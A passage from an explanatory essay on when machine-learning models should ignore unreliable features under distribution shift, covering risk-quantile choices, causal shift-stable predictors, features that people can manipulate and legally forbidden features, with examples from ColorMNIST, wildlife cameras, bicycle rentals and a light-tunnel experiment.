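Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the worst case, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the median environment. In the two-cue example, suppose 80% of environments resemble the training data and 20% have the reversed relation. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the developer should follow the second cue, because its error is 5% in more than 75% of environments. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the developer should ignore the second cue, because any 90% of environments must include some reversed ones.

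The choice of $\alpha$ can hide a serious failure. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the second cue would still be preferred even if it were wrong every time in the other 20% of environments. A developer who cares about the size of rare failures needs a high $\alpha$ or a different measure.

On ColorMNIST, raising $\alpha$ eventually made the model ignore colour. The method reached 71.4% accuracy, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on grey digits. The correlation between colour and label reverses in the test environment but not in either training environment. The method could handle this reversal only because it assumes that errors in new environments may exceed the largest error seen in training.

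Tests with many environments are closer to the intended use. On photographs of wild animals from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones, ERM had an average loss of 1.31 and a loss of 5.25 on its worst camera. With $\alpha = 0.99$, these fell to 0.99 and 3.55. On a set of molecules, the same setting reduced the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16 and raised the average slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053. More caution did little harm to average performance here, although neither test shows which features the models stopped using.

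A defender of invariance could object that future environments may not come from the same distribution as past ones. A new recording system or a deliberate attack may be unlike anything in the training data, and then $\alpha$ no longer gives the probability of success.

### Removing a connection instead of a feature

Dropping a whole feature can be a crude way to remove one unreliable connection. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes three levels of precision. At the first, the model uses some of the observed features and drops the rest. At the second, it predicts as if someone had set a feature independently of its usual causes, which cuts every connection leading into that feature. At the third, it calculates what a feature would have been if another had taken a reference value, which can remove a single connection.

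For example, suppose a model estimates how ill patients are from a reading that rises with severity and falls with the dose of a drug:

$$\text{reading} = \text{severity} - \text{dose}$$

One hospital gives each patient a drug dose equal to half the severity of their illness, and another gives no drug. Each unit of the drug lowers the patient's reading by one, so a patient with severity 10 has a reading of 5 at the first hospital and 10 at the second. If a developer leaves the dose out of the model because dosing policy varies, a model trained at the first hospital could learn to double the reading, and would then estimate a severity of 20 at the second. Adding the dose back to the reading gives 10 at both. This correction uses only the dose's effect on the reading, which is stable, and not the link between high doses and severe illness, which changes with dosing policy.

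The higher levels keep more information but require more knowledge. A developer can always estimate the first kind of predictor from data, but the third requires assumptions about how the features affect one another, such as that a unit of the drug has the same effect at every hospital. If those assumptions are doubtful, dropping more of the information may be safer.

Subbaswamy and colleagues also compared a model that used an unstable relation with a stable model that did not. In a linear simulation, they drew the relation's strength from a normal distribution centred on its training value of 5. The model that used the relation had a lower average error than the stable model as long as the standard deviation was below about 3.1, but its worst-case error was higher for every distribution they tried.

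The same trade-off appeared in predictions of hourly bicycle rentals in new seasons. A model with all four weather features had an average squared error of 51, compared with 58 for a stable model that used only humidity and wind speed. But its errors in the new seasons had a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model. The stable model had the higher average error even though the researchers had used held-out data from all the seasons to choose its features. Someone who has to plan for the worst season could still reasonably prefer the stable model.

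### Features that people can manipulate

Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. A customer who installs safety features lowers both the predicted and the true risk. Choosing another colour may lower the premium without changing the risk. If the insurer ignores colour, customers can't lower their premium by choosing a different one.

They tested this kind of manipulation with a light tunnel, a physical device with an adjustable lamp and several sensors. To lower each model's average prediction, a program chose among up to 49 ways of disturbing two of the sensors. It strongly affected only the model that used every sensor, which had the highest error when the program had many options. Once the program had at least five options, the model with the lowest error used the lamp settings and two sensors that the program could not disturb.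 Ignoring the manipulable sensors was therefore enough, and a model that used only the lamp settings was less accurate under normal conditions.

Ignoring everything that a manipulator can influence may also be too cautious. In another example from the same paper, a signal matches a yes-or-no label exactly in one setting and is wrong with a fixed probability, say 10%, in another. A manipulator can choose the setting but can't otherwise affect the signal. A model that ignores both the setting and the signal can only guess, while a model that follows the signal is right at least 90% of the time, whichever setting the manipulator chooses.

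Using the feature selectively gives an attacker another possible way to cause errors, which is to imitate the context in which the model trusts the feature. In the driving example, someone could put up a false crossing on the open road and then drive so that the neighbour's cue is always wrong. If this happened in more than 2.3% of open-road cases, the selective car would be less accurate on average than one that always ignores the neighbour. If it happened in more than 21%, the selective car's accuracy in its worst context would also fall below the other car's 75%. The threshold for average accuracy is much lower because the selective car gains its advantage at genuine crossings, which are rare.

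A developer would look for a source of context that the attacker cannot change, such as a secure map. The developer could also use the cue only to make the car more cautious. The car would stop whenever its own view showed a reason to stop, and also when the neighbour braked at a crossing. An attacker could then cause needless stops, which have their own dangers, but could not make the car miss a stop it would have made without the cue.

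### Rare contexts and forbidden features

A developer may not know where a feature is reliable, or may have too few examples to find out. The number needed depends heavily on how much the feature helps. Suppose the car's own view is right at 75% of crossings, the neighbour is right at 95%, and their errors are independent. The developer would need about 45 labelled crossings for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the neighbour were right at only 80% of crossings, the developer would need about 1,100.

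One argument for ignoring the feature is that the benefits that are hardest to establish are often small, so ignoring them does little harm. But a large benefit in a very rare context can also go unnoticed. Feature annotations like those that ENP uses can help reveal such benefits.

Methods that search for invariant features automatically have a similar problem. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), when training environments differ too little, many combinations of features look almost invariant but are not. A developer who already knows which feature is dangerous can delete it without searching.

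There can also be legal or ethical reasons to ignore a feature. If the law forbids a lender to use an attribute, higher accuracy doesn't make its use acceptable. Kühne and colleagues add that models with a fixed set of features are easy to audit, which matters in regulated areas such as lending. A rule that changes which features it uses is harder to check, though Zuo and Wang's method reduces this difficulty by choosing from a list of feature sets that the developer can restrict.

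Even when a ban applies, a defender of selective use can ask for measurements of the ban's effect on each group and for better data on the remaining features. In the cancer study, for example, race was useful partly because family history was less informative for Black participants. More complete family histories could reduce that difference without giving the model race as an input.
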